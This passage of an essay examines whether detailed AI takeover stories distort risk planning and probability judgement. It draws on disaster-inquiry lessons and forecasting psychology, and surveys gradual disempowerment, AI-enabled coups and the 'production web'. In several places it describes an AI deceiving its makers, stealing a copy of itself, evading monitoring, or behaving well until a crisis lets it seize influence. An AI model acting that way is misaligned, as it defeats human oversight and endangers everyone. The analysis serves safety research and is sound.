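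There had been warnings here too. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, worried that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. In 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but less consistently to prevent them. He repeated the point twice in 2014.

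Focusing on the worst case may also have slowed the first decisions about covid. Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government had focused too much on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

Hallett didn't think officials were wrong to put influenza first. It was, and still is, the biggest predictable pandemic risk. She also agreed with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of covid. But she rejected the excuse that nobody could have foreseen such a disease. SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, had both appeared in the previous 20 years, and one of the experts called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet".

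Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, said it didn't have the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. A staff shortage is one reason people settle for a single scenario, but it doesn't explain why the one large scenario left out any attempt to stop the disease.

Some of the influenza planning was still useful. The government based much of the Coronavirus Act 2020 on a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, and hospitals used masks and gloves from the influenza stockpile, though it had no gowns. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that it made sense to have a practical plan for what to do when all else fails. These preparations were useful because any severe respiratory pandemic requires emergency powers and protective equipment. Britain had also stockpiled antiviral drugs for influenza, which were little use against a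 different virus.

### Places that planned from SARS or MERS

South Korea and Taiwan had also each learned from one disease. After an outbreak of MERS in its hospitals in 2015, South Korea allowed new tests to be approved quickly in an emergency and let investigators use phone and payment records to trace contacts. It approved its first covid test about two weeks after finding its first case. Taiwan had set up a command centre for epidemics after SARS, and it began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. By the end of 2020, covid had killed about 900 people in South Korea and seven in Taiwan, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain.

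British officials had also studied SARS, but they used it to estimate how large an outbreak of a new disease might be, and their estimate was far too low. South Korea and Taiwan used their outbreaks to decide what they needed to be able to do, such as test people quickly and trace their contacts. Those abilities were still useful when the next outbreak was thousands of times bigger, because finding infected people helps stop almost any disease that spreads from person to person.

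They were also lucky that covid resembled the diseases they had learned from, SARS and MERS. But unlike SARS, covid spread widely among people without symptoms, so a country that had learned only to look for travellers with a fever would have missed many cases. Preparation may not be the only reason for the low number of deaths, since many people in both places were already used to wearing masks. Both also had large outbreaks in 2022, when a much more infectious variant got past their controls, although most people had been vaccinated by then.

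### Movie-plot threats

Unlike leaking pipes or viruses, terrorists can study a government's plans and choose where to attack. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised officials who defend against detailed imagined attacks, such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters. In a later essay, listed on his blog under *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threats"*, he defined such a "movie-plot threat" as "an overly specific attack scenario".

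Schneier objects that this kind of security works only if the defenders guess right. If they spend billions protecting the subway and terrorists bomb a bus, they have wasted the money. He accepts that the subway is safer, but if the terrorists don't much care which target they hit, the defences just move the attack. This substitution can defeat a defence even when the defenders have understood the original threat perfectly.

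He also explains that officials keep defending particular targets because it protects their careers, whether or not it makes the country safer. Voters like to see something being done, and a guarded stadium is more visible than a larger intelligence budget. An official in charge of one tunnel is responsible only for that tunnel, so a bomb in another tunnel isn't that official's failure. And after an attack on a chemical plant, everyone will ask why nobody protected chemical plants.

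Schneier would rather spend the money on finding terrorists and cutting off their funds, which can stop them whatever they are planning, and on emergency services. Ambulances and rescue teams are useful after any attack and, as Schneier pointed out soon after Hurricane Katrina, after natural disasters too.

Schneier's essay is an argument, not a study, and it gives no figures for how often terrorists switch targets. The 2008 Mumbai attacks fit his argument. He observed afterwards that people had been worrying about exotic plots, but the attackers needed only guns and grenades. He also concedes that some targets are more attractive than others. A small bomb can kill everyone on an aeroplane, for instance, so guarding aeroplanes is worth something even if the attacker switches to a bus, where the bomb may do less damage.

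A defence prompted by one attack can also protect against many others. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors. A ban on small blades stops hijackers who would use one, but a strong door obstructs a hijacker with any weapon, because anyone who wants to fly the plane has to get into the cockpit. The designers had assumed that the danger would come from the cabin, though, and the doors later made a different disaster possible. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

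### How far the comparison goes

All of these fields had experience to draw on. Rasmussen's team could estimate the chance of a small break because engineers had records of how often pipes, pumps and valves fail. British officials knew about several influenza pandemics as well as SARS and MERS. The inquiries criticise planners largely for not using what they or their colleagues already knew.

People who study AI takeover have much less evidence to use. They can learn something about the early steps of a route, such as getting past a company's monitoring, from incidents with present AI models, just as the operators at Three Mile Island could have learned from Davis-Besse. They have no similar record for the later steps, so a single takeover story is more likely to leave out something important, and the omission is harder to find. Studying ten stories instead of one wouldn't supply the missing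 records.

The other fields could also correct their mistakes. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission recommended better training and studying a wider range of accidents, and the industry still had dozens of other reactors to improve. After an AI takeover, people might not be able to revise their plans.

These cases also can't show how often planning around one disaster fails. Three Mile Island and covid are well documented because something went badly wrong, and governments don't hold public inquiries into a pipe that didn't break or an outbreak that a narrow plan happened to stop. The Kemeny Commission warned that it had investigated one accident at one plant and hadn't examined the whole industry.

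Inquiries are also carried out in hindsight, when it is easy to pick out the memo about the stuck valve or the expert who expected a coronavirus. At the time, these were among many warnings, including some about disasters that never came. A fair test would compare organisations that planned around one disaster with similar ones that planned around several, and count the successes as well as the failures. The comparison between Britain and South Korea comes closest, but both countries had planned around a single disease.

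## Which catastrophes can a takeover story leave out?

Anyone preparing for Sable would look for an AI that deceives its makers, steals a copy of itself and attacks. But researchers have described catastrophes in which no AI does any of those things. People might willingly hand over power a little at a time. A small group might seize power using AIs that obey every order, or society might break down until nobody is in charge.

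### What the Sable story takes for granted

In 2019, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like*, an early account of slow failure. He thought AI was unlikely to disempower humanity suddenly, and told two other stories.

One catastrophe a takeover story can leave out is a gradual loss of control. People train AIs to improve things they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes or how satisfied people say they are. The AIs get steadily better at improving these numbers, which isn't the same as preventing crime or making people happy. As companies and governments rely on these AIs more, people find it harder to steer society towards anything they can't measure.

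In the other story, AIs pick up a desire for influence during training and behave well as long as doing so gains them influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes some automated systems fail. The failures spread, and the AIs come out of the crisis too powerful for people to remove.

Takeover stories differ mainly in how suddenly AI improves, how many AIs take over, and how their goals went wrong. Sable's abilities leap ahead overnight, it acts as one mind, and it has goals nobody gave it. In Christiano's stories, AI improves gradually and many systems share the power. The AIs in the measurement story have roughly the goals people gave them, but those goals were the wrong ones. Other combinations are possible. Kokotajlo once described one in which AI improves gradually across the whole economy until one AI buys enough computing power to pull far ahead of its rivals.

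The speed of a story also affects what else its readers have to believe. The writer of a slow story has to explain why people would keep using a dangerous AI for years, usually by saying that anyone who stops using AI will lose to a competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to explain this, since nobody finds out about Sable in time, but their story does require Sable to have extraordinary abilities so that it can beat humanity from hiding. The AIs in the measurement story never have to beat anyone, because people keep giving them more to do.

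So a reader who finds Sable's abilities far-fetched still has no reason to dismiss the slow stories. (A reader who trusts governments to act on warnings does have one.)

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AIs. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But they think it matters more that none of these institutions has ever been able to run without people.

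Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies make things that people want. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to give citizens less say. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do before it dies out.

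Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly all work. Companies that keep human staff and managers lose business to companies that don't. As wages shrink, people matter less as customers. The government gets its money by taxing AI companies' profits, so it has less reason to educate people or listen to them. It can also put down protests with machines that don't refuse orders. AI companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation.

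Each of these changes can make sense to the person who makes it, so the final result can come about without anyone wanting it. For example, a manager cuts costs, a minister keeps up with a rival country, and a lonely person talks to an AI that never loses patience.

People might lose their influence even as they get richer, and the fast-growing economy would make the loss hard to notice. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities.

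The computer scientist Andrew Critch tells a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Some businesses adopt software that can do a manager's job, and the rest fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and energy trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They also sell people excellent goods very cheaply, so it is hard to convince a court that they are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong things, people can't live without the companies. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

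Critch then changes the details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competition keeps favouring whoever automates faster. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Similarly, shutting down one AI or one company might not stop the production web, and he thinks people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete. (Critch chose all three variations himself, so they illustrate this claim without doing much to prove it.)

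Gradual loss of control is hard to draw as a route. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, but its flowchart shows a fairly simple chain from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and then to people who can't afford to live. This chain leaves out most of what Kulveit and colleagues consider distinctive about the process, such as companies using their wealth to change the laws that might have restrained them.

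### Many smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock it would once have recovered from.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe, governments watch everyone, and hackers can get into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and those who no longer trust their governments or each other can't organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation collapses.

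This scenario ends in ruin without any AI in control. Preparing for it would mean working on problems that takeover researchers often leave to others, such as fraud, surveillance and unemployment. Kasirzadeh wants people to study these problems and existential risk together, because separate groups of experts could each miss harms that become dangerous only in combination.

The weakest part of Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as covid showed. That explains how a crisis could spread everywhere but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from covid.

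Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual stories leave something out too, namely people fighting back. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, so in their accounts society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and expecting very powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before it exists.

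Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair, because both works mention resistance. In Kasirzadeh's account of surveillance, citizens resist and governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that they might not, because the companies that gain from automation would also gain influence over politics and culture. But Jedlička is right that resistance always fails in these stories, and neither work shows that it must. He thinks conflict could lead to many more outcomes, though he doesn't think it would make the future safe.

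### AIs that obey the wrong people

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe another danger, that a few people could use AI to seize a country. A coup normally needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the government running, and it can fail if some of them refuse. If AIs can do those jobs, the plotters might not need anyone else's help.

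A story about AI takeover can leave out people using AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that answer to the leader personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, and the models could pass on that loyalty when they help build later ones. Or a small group could keep for itself an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

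The AIs in these plots might be perfectly obedient, so the result would be a human dictatorship, possibly a very long one, rather than an AI takeover. Monitoring the AIs would reveal nothing, except perhaps in the secret training case, and the plotters might be the ones doing it.

### How researchers divided the risk

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was to have been each of these kinds. They received 75 responses.

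The average answer gave 16% to takeover by a single superintelligent AI, as in the Sable story. Christiano's story about influence-seeking AIs got 16% and his story about measurement got 18%. War and deliberate misuse together got 26%, and everything else got 25%. (The total is 101% because of rounding.)

On these figures, a story like Sable's covers about a sixth of the risk. Some of the rest also involves takeover, since Christiano's stories bring the total for takeover to about half, and some people counted variations on the same three stories as "everything else". Some individual opinions were also very different from the averages. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch of a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction.

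The survey is old, and everyone in it already worked on the risks of AI. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, not how likely the scenarios were. 73% answered that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Neither survey shows how researchers would divide the risk now, after several years of rapid progress.

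### Safeguards that help with one danger and not another

A company that thinks only about Sable will probably focus on catching strange thoughts and stolen files. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure how much of the economy belongs to AI, how many major business decisions AIs make, and whether people can still understand the law. A company could pass every test for strange thoughts and stolen files while these other measures got steadily worse.

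Some safeguards can even increase another risk:

| Safeguard | Helps against | Misses | Could worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard AI models against theft and escape | An AI like Sable; outsiders who steal a model | AIs that people willingly put in charge | Coups by insiders, if secrecy means that few others know what the AI can do |
| Make each AI do what its owner wants | AIs with goals of their own | Competition that pushes people out of institutions | Coups, if the owner is a would-be dictator |
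| Put the most advanced AI in one closely supervised project | Developers racing each other and neglecting safety | Harms from AI that is already in wide use | Coups by whoever controls the project |
| Have governments share out the income from AI | Poverty caused by lost jobs | An AI like Sable; coups | Gradual disempowerment, if people come to depend on a government that doesn't need them |

A single AGI project is the clearest case where measures against different catastrophes conflict. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, like the system for limiting nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks call for many separate bodies that each watch part of society and share what they find. She believes governments could combine the two. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines merging Western countries' efforts. There would be fewer competitors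 and so less reason to hurry. The effect on security is less clear, because a single project could have fewer systems to protect but might provoke bigger attacks sooner. Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether merging would be good overall, and tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

Keeping the projects separate also has a drawback. *AI centralization and the one ring* acknowledges that high safety standards may be harder to maintain when many groups are developing AI. Someone who had read only about Sable and someone who had read only about coups might both find the decision easy, but they would decide differently.

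Sharing out income would keep people fed during gradual disempowerment, but people who once funded the government through taxes would then depend on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's welfare would depend even more on the government continuing to care about them, just as it lost its practical reasons to do so. They don't conclude that governments should leave people poor. But they think limits on AI and taxes on its profits would mostly delay disempowerment, especially if countries that adopted them fell behind countries that didn't.

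### Do the other paths end in takeover anyway?

If all these paths eventually led to an AI takeover, a takeover story might leave out little. O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, who mapped possible failures in an AI Safety Camp project, argue for something like this. Their "singleton attractor hypothesis" is that a world with advanced AI will tend to end up with a single dominant AI, wherever it starts.

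Some people consider the alternatives to takeover by a single AI unstable. If one company or country used AI to rule the world, its leaders would rely on the AI more and more until they were figureheads. If many AIs competed for power, the one that improved fastest would overtake the others. It could learn to do anything its rivals did, so it would gain nothing by cooperating with them.

That last step is doubtful. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from having him do the typing, because it gives her more time to operate. A stronger AI could benefit from trade with weaker ones for the same reason. It might prefer to take their computers by force, but then the argument depends on force being easy, and the weaker AIs could defend themselves or join together. The hypothesis also fits Kasirzadeh's story badly. If civilisation collapses permanently, there may be no power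 stations or chip factories left for a dominant AI to use.

A takeover story works better for coups. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those AIs in check. If the AIs had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves. Preventing coups might therefore also prevent some AI takeovers.

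Gradual disempowerment is a harder case because it could well end in AI takeover, since AIs would be making the decisions that shape humanity's future and people would have no way to take those decisions back. But if a single AI did come to dominate such a world, it would do so after people had already lost their influence, and spending the previous decades watching for an AI to escape wouldn't have helped them keep it.

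Takeover by an AI like Sable and gradual disempowerment share only some causes. Competition can push a company to release an AI like Sable before anyone understands it, and can also push companies to replace their managers with AI, so reducing competition would help in both cases. But Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking, which count against most takeover stories, do little to weaken the case for gradual disempowerment, because it doesn't require a power-seeking AI.

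Christiano suspected that the production web was mostly a story about misaligned AIs. He asked why an AI that really served its company's shareholders would go on using up the oxygen they breathe, when it could explain the danger to them and help them negotiate with other companies. He also thought that setting aside enough resources for people would put a company at only a tiny disadvantage. If he was right, anyone who works on aligning individual AIs is already working to prevent the production web.

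Critch replied by describing a board of directors that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less well, and the board tells it to carry on. Every board would like all the others to stop skipping meetings, but they never reach an agreement. Critch accepted that providing for people would cost little in the long run, but thought that companies which ignored human needs could gain a decisive lead early on.

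They disagreed about whether AIs that faithfully serve rival owners would also help those owners cooperate. The Sable story can't help settle this, because Sable serves no owner and sabotages its rivals.

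## Does a detailed story distort judgement of how likely it is?

A detailed story tends to make its own outcome seem more likely and the outcomes it leaves out less likely. Psychologists have measured both effects, sometimes in professional forecasters, mechanics and doctors. The two errors push an estimate of total risk in opposite directions, so someone who has just read about Sable may worry too much about AI takeover or too little.

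### Adding a cause

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul to estimate the probability of a future event. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would completely suspend relations in 1983.

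The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any future that contains both events also contains a suspension. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that professional forecasters gave an average probability of 0.14% to a suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. Two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone, and psychologists call the mistake of judging them so the conjunction fallacy. Students made the same mistake. They gave 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

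Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are to happen. An invasion of Poland would have made a suspension much more likely, and that higher probability raises their estimate of both happening.

Another of their experiments supports this. They asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than just to have had a heart attack. For other students, the combined statement was that he had had a heart attack and that a second, unrelated man was over 55. Only 29% of them made the same error, although the second man was just as likely to be over 55 as the first.

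Takeover stories are full of such links. Sable has money, so it can hire helpers, so it can get into biology laboratories. Each step makes the next easier to believe, but adding steps makes the whole story less probable. Yudkowsky criticised other people's predictions for this long before he co-wrote the Sable story. In *Conjunction Fallacy* he describes the Istanbul experiment and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. In *Burdensome Details* he imagines a prediction about an arms race and asks how anyone knows that China will be the country involved.

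The Istanbul experiment doesn't show that any forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The version about Poland also gave a plausible reason for a suspension, which the other group may not have thought of. If so, that group's estimate of 0.14% may have been too low, and the difference between the groups was partly due to a lack of imagination. This can't explain the heart attack result, because those students saw both statements.

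The objection matters for takeover stories because readers can learn from them. Someone who had never considered that software could hire people to do physical work has a good reason to raise their estimate of AI takeover after reading about Sable. But they should also raise it for every other route on which an AI hires people. The mistake is to judge Sable's route more likely than they had judged takeover in general before reading, without raising their estimate for takeover in general.

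Tversky and Kahneman found that people make this error less often when they think about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. A reader could try this by imagining 100 futures that end in AI takeover and asking how many include a virus that gives people cancer.

### Imagining an outcome

Even a story with no surprising causes in it can change a person's expectations. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. (Carter won, so an outcome that people have been led to expect isn't necessarily a wrong one.)

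In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game but didn't predict a better win-loss record, so the effect doesn't always appear. In both experiments, asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no difference.

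*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed studies of this type and offered a reason for their results. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and see how well it fits what they know. This changes what information they look for and how they interpret it, which puts alternative outcomes at a disadvantage. Any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should therefore be enough to raise their confidence in it. On this account, the writers of a takeover scenario are more exposed to the effect than their readers, since they may spend months treating the scenario as true.

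Hirt and Markman (1995) found that people who explained two different outcomes made less biased predictions than people who explained one, provided that the second was plausible. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first. Yudkowsky and Soares's invitation to write an equally detailed story in which things go well is therefore good advice whether or not someone believes the Sable story. But writing the happy story probably won't help someone who finds it ridiculous.

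### The car that wouldn't start

The other error is in judging the likelihood of stories that nobody tells. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested for this error with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, plus a branch for "all other problems". People shown the diagram estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

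Some people got a diagram with three of the branches missing. Everything on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so that number should have risen sharply. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Who saw the diagram, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full diagram | What "other" should have become | What "other" became |
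|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students who weren't shown a branch for the ignition mostly didn't account for ignition failure. They moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" in the first case and 28% in the second, and gave the rest to the branches they were shown.

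Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations. People might not think of the missing causes. They might think of them but assign them to the wrong branch, as when someone counts a faulty ignition as an engine problem. Or they might trust the diagram and assume that its designers included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found that the first explanation applied broadly, the second added to the problem when the categories were unclear, and the third explained none of it.

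This suggests that warning readers that a story is only an example may not solve the problem. The students' instructions said that the branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities, which was why there was a category for other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise tell readers that Sable's path is one of many, and Anthropic's February list of eight pathways had an entry for "Other pathways". If people respond to these as the students did, they will agree with the warning and still assign too little probability to other paths.

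Based on the 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, someone who knows only the Sable story should assign about five-sixths of the risk to other scenarios.

### Too high or too low?

Suppose the chance of a takeover like Sable's is really 2%, and that of a takeover by all other routes is 10%. If the routes are mutually exclusive, the total is 12%. Three readers of the Sable story, who all forget most of the other routes, might judge it like this:

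| Reader | A route like Sable's | All other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the story gripping | 15% | 3% | 18% |
| Finds it fairly convincing | 8% | 3% | 11% |
| Finds the virus ridiculous | 0.5% | 3% | 3.5% |

The first reader's total is too high and the third's is far too low. Alexander was worried about readers like the third when he complained about the story's plot twists. Rejecting the story would have done little harm if the third reader had thought of the other routes.

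The second reader's total is nearly right because the two errors almost cancel, but the errors still matter when this reader decides what to do about the risk. Someone who divided a budget in proportion to these estimates would spend 73% of it on routes like Sable's, which account for 17% of the risk.

An experiment on medical students suggests that such errors affect what people do. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described the same patient, a woman with a fever and a headache, to 148 fourth-year students. All of them read that many diagnoses were possible. Half were given only sinusitis as an example, while the rest were also given four other, more serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second.

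In a second study, the fault tree experimenters asked people how likely a car was to fail to start at all, and those who saw the shortened diagram gave lower estimates. This is consistent with the flood experiment, in which a single cause was enough to raise the estimate. The flood experiment compared one cause with none, and the fault tree study compared a few causes with more, but in both, people who had read about more causes gave higher estimates. Neither result shows how many causes a person should read about before their estimate is correct.

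### Why more stories aren't a simple cure

Mentioning more routes to takeover makes people less likely to forget some of them, but it can also raise the total of their probability estimates without limit.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. In their theory each description has some amount of support *s*, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. When somebody compares a description A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

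s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

"Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same thing, but people usually judge the second more likely. The list may remind them of accidents they had forgotten, or make each one more prominent. Tversky and Koehler call listing the cases in this way *unpacking*.

As an invented example, suppose a person's support for "AI takes over" is 1 and for "AI doesn't take over" is 9. Then somebody lists four routes to takeover that each have a support of 0.6, or three ways to avoid it that each have a support of 5:

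| What the person has in mind | Support for takeover | Support for no takeover | Judged chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Four routes to takeover | 2.4 | 9 | 21% |
| Three ways to avoid it | 1 | 15 | 6% |
| Both lists | 2.4 | 15 | 14% |

The person may have learned nothing new, yet the estimate ranges from 6% to 21%. Somebody who wanted to alarm an audience could unpack the disasters, and somebody who wanted to reassure it could unpack the escapes. (Dividing one route into steps that must all happen can have the opposite effect, as in the multiple-stage fallacy.)

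Redelmeier and colleagues found large effects of this kind among expert physicians in Tel Aviv. They described a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each of 52 physicians to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live for between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live for more than ten years. These estimates add up to 164%, although exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen.

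Asking people about an outcome doesn't by itself make them overrate it. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about the same patient and asked half of them for the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital and the other half for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The overestimate comes instead from describing one possibility in detail and lumping the alternatives together. So asking "What is the chance of AI takeover?" needn't bias the answer, but asking about takeover by a stolen model with a virus probably does.

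Telling people that their numbers must add up to 100% doesn't stop the list of possibilities from affecting their estimates either. Redelmeier and colleagues gave that instruction to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who followed it when assessing a woman with abdominal pain. Doctors whose list named two diagnoses gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors whose list named three more gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The estimate for one of the two original diagnoses, a stomach infection, was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

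The psychologist Philip Tetlock saw a related problem in political experts. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* quotes his description of consultants who ask businesspeople to imagine a wider range of futures and write full stories about them, to make them less overconfident. Tetlock tried this with experts, who in one exercise thought through how Canada might hold together or break up. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that after such exercises, some experts gave the alternatives probabilities that added up to more than one.

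Tetlock's main finding was that open-minded "foxes" predict better than "hedgehogs", who fit everything into one big theory. But detailed scenarios distorted the foxes' judgement more. The foxes were good at seeing how each scenario could happen, so they raised their estimates for too many of them, while the hedgehogs more readily dismissed any scenario that their theory ruled out. An open-minded reader who works through Sable, the production web and an AI-enabled coup, and finds each of them quite believable, could make the foxes' mistake.

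Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific possibility with all the others grouped together. For AI takeover, that would mean describing the futures in which people keep control as carefully as those in which they lose it. This should at least stop an estimate from depending on which outcome is described in more detail. It wouldn't show how much detail to use, and in the invented example the estimate still moves from 10% to 14% when the person has both lists.

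### The year in the title

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, acknowledges in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that writing a scenario "in painstaking detail" might lead its writers to overestimate the scenario's likelihood, because it becomes easier to imagine than the ones they haven't written. The paper calls this the simulation heuristic, psychologists' term for judging how likely an event is by how easily one can imagine it happening.

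They also expected events to happen later than the title suggests. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, meaning the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance it would have arrived, was 2028. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was in the early 2030s. Many readers nonetheless took 2027 as a firm prediction.

The story's year was meant as roughly the most likely single year, which can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI will arrive later, and the median falls in 2029. The forecaster could reasonably set a story in 2027 while betting that AGI will arrive after that.

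Readers could have learned from the authors' other statements that the median forecasts were later than the story's schedule, but a story has to be set at a particular time. Even a reader who knows the medians spends a long time imagining an AI taking over on the earlier schedule. Koehler's account suggests that this would make the schedule seem more likely, even with a footnote to the contrary. A title without a year might have reduced the confusion, though it would also have been less memorable.

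The AI Futures Project concedes that people who write a scenario can become more confident while staying confused about the parts they glossed over, and that some of this is probably unavoidable. But it argues that writing a scenario clears up more confusion than arguing in the abstract, and that outside reviewers can find some of the confusion that remains.

It offers no measurements to support this, but the idea is plausible. The claim that "governments would step in before things got that bad" seems less sensible once somebody has to write down which government acts, in which month, and what it knows by then. Someone who disagrees can then dispute a specific detail, such as the month. An abstract claim gives critics less to dispute, so its errors can survive longer.

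The experiments also give the defence some support, because participants misjudged vague categories as well as detailed ones. The Stanford doctors gave too little weight to "none of the above", which is about as abstract as a diagnosis can be. People who have never pictured how AI could take over might likewise underestimate the chance that it will take over somehow.

Still, understanding how something could happen is different from knowing how likely it is. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on a probability, but that relying on them as the main way to estimate probabilities could be "highly misleading". The details of a takeover story are therefore most harmful when people use it to estimate risk.

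### Are specialists immune?

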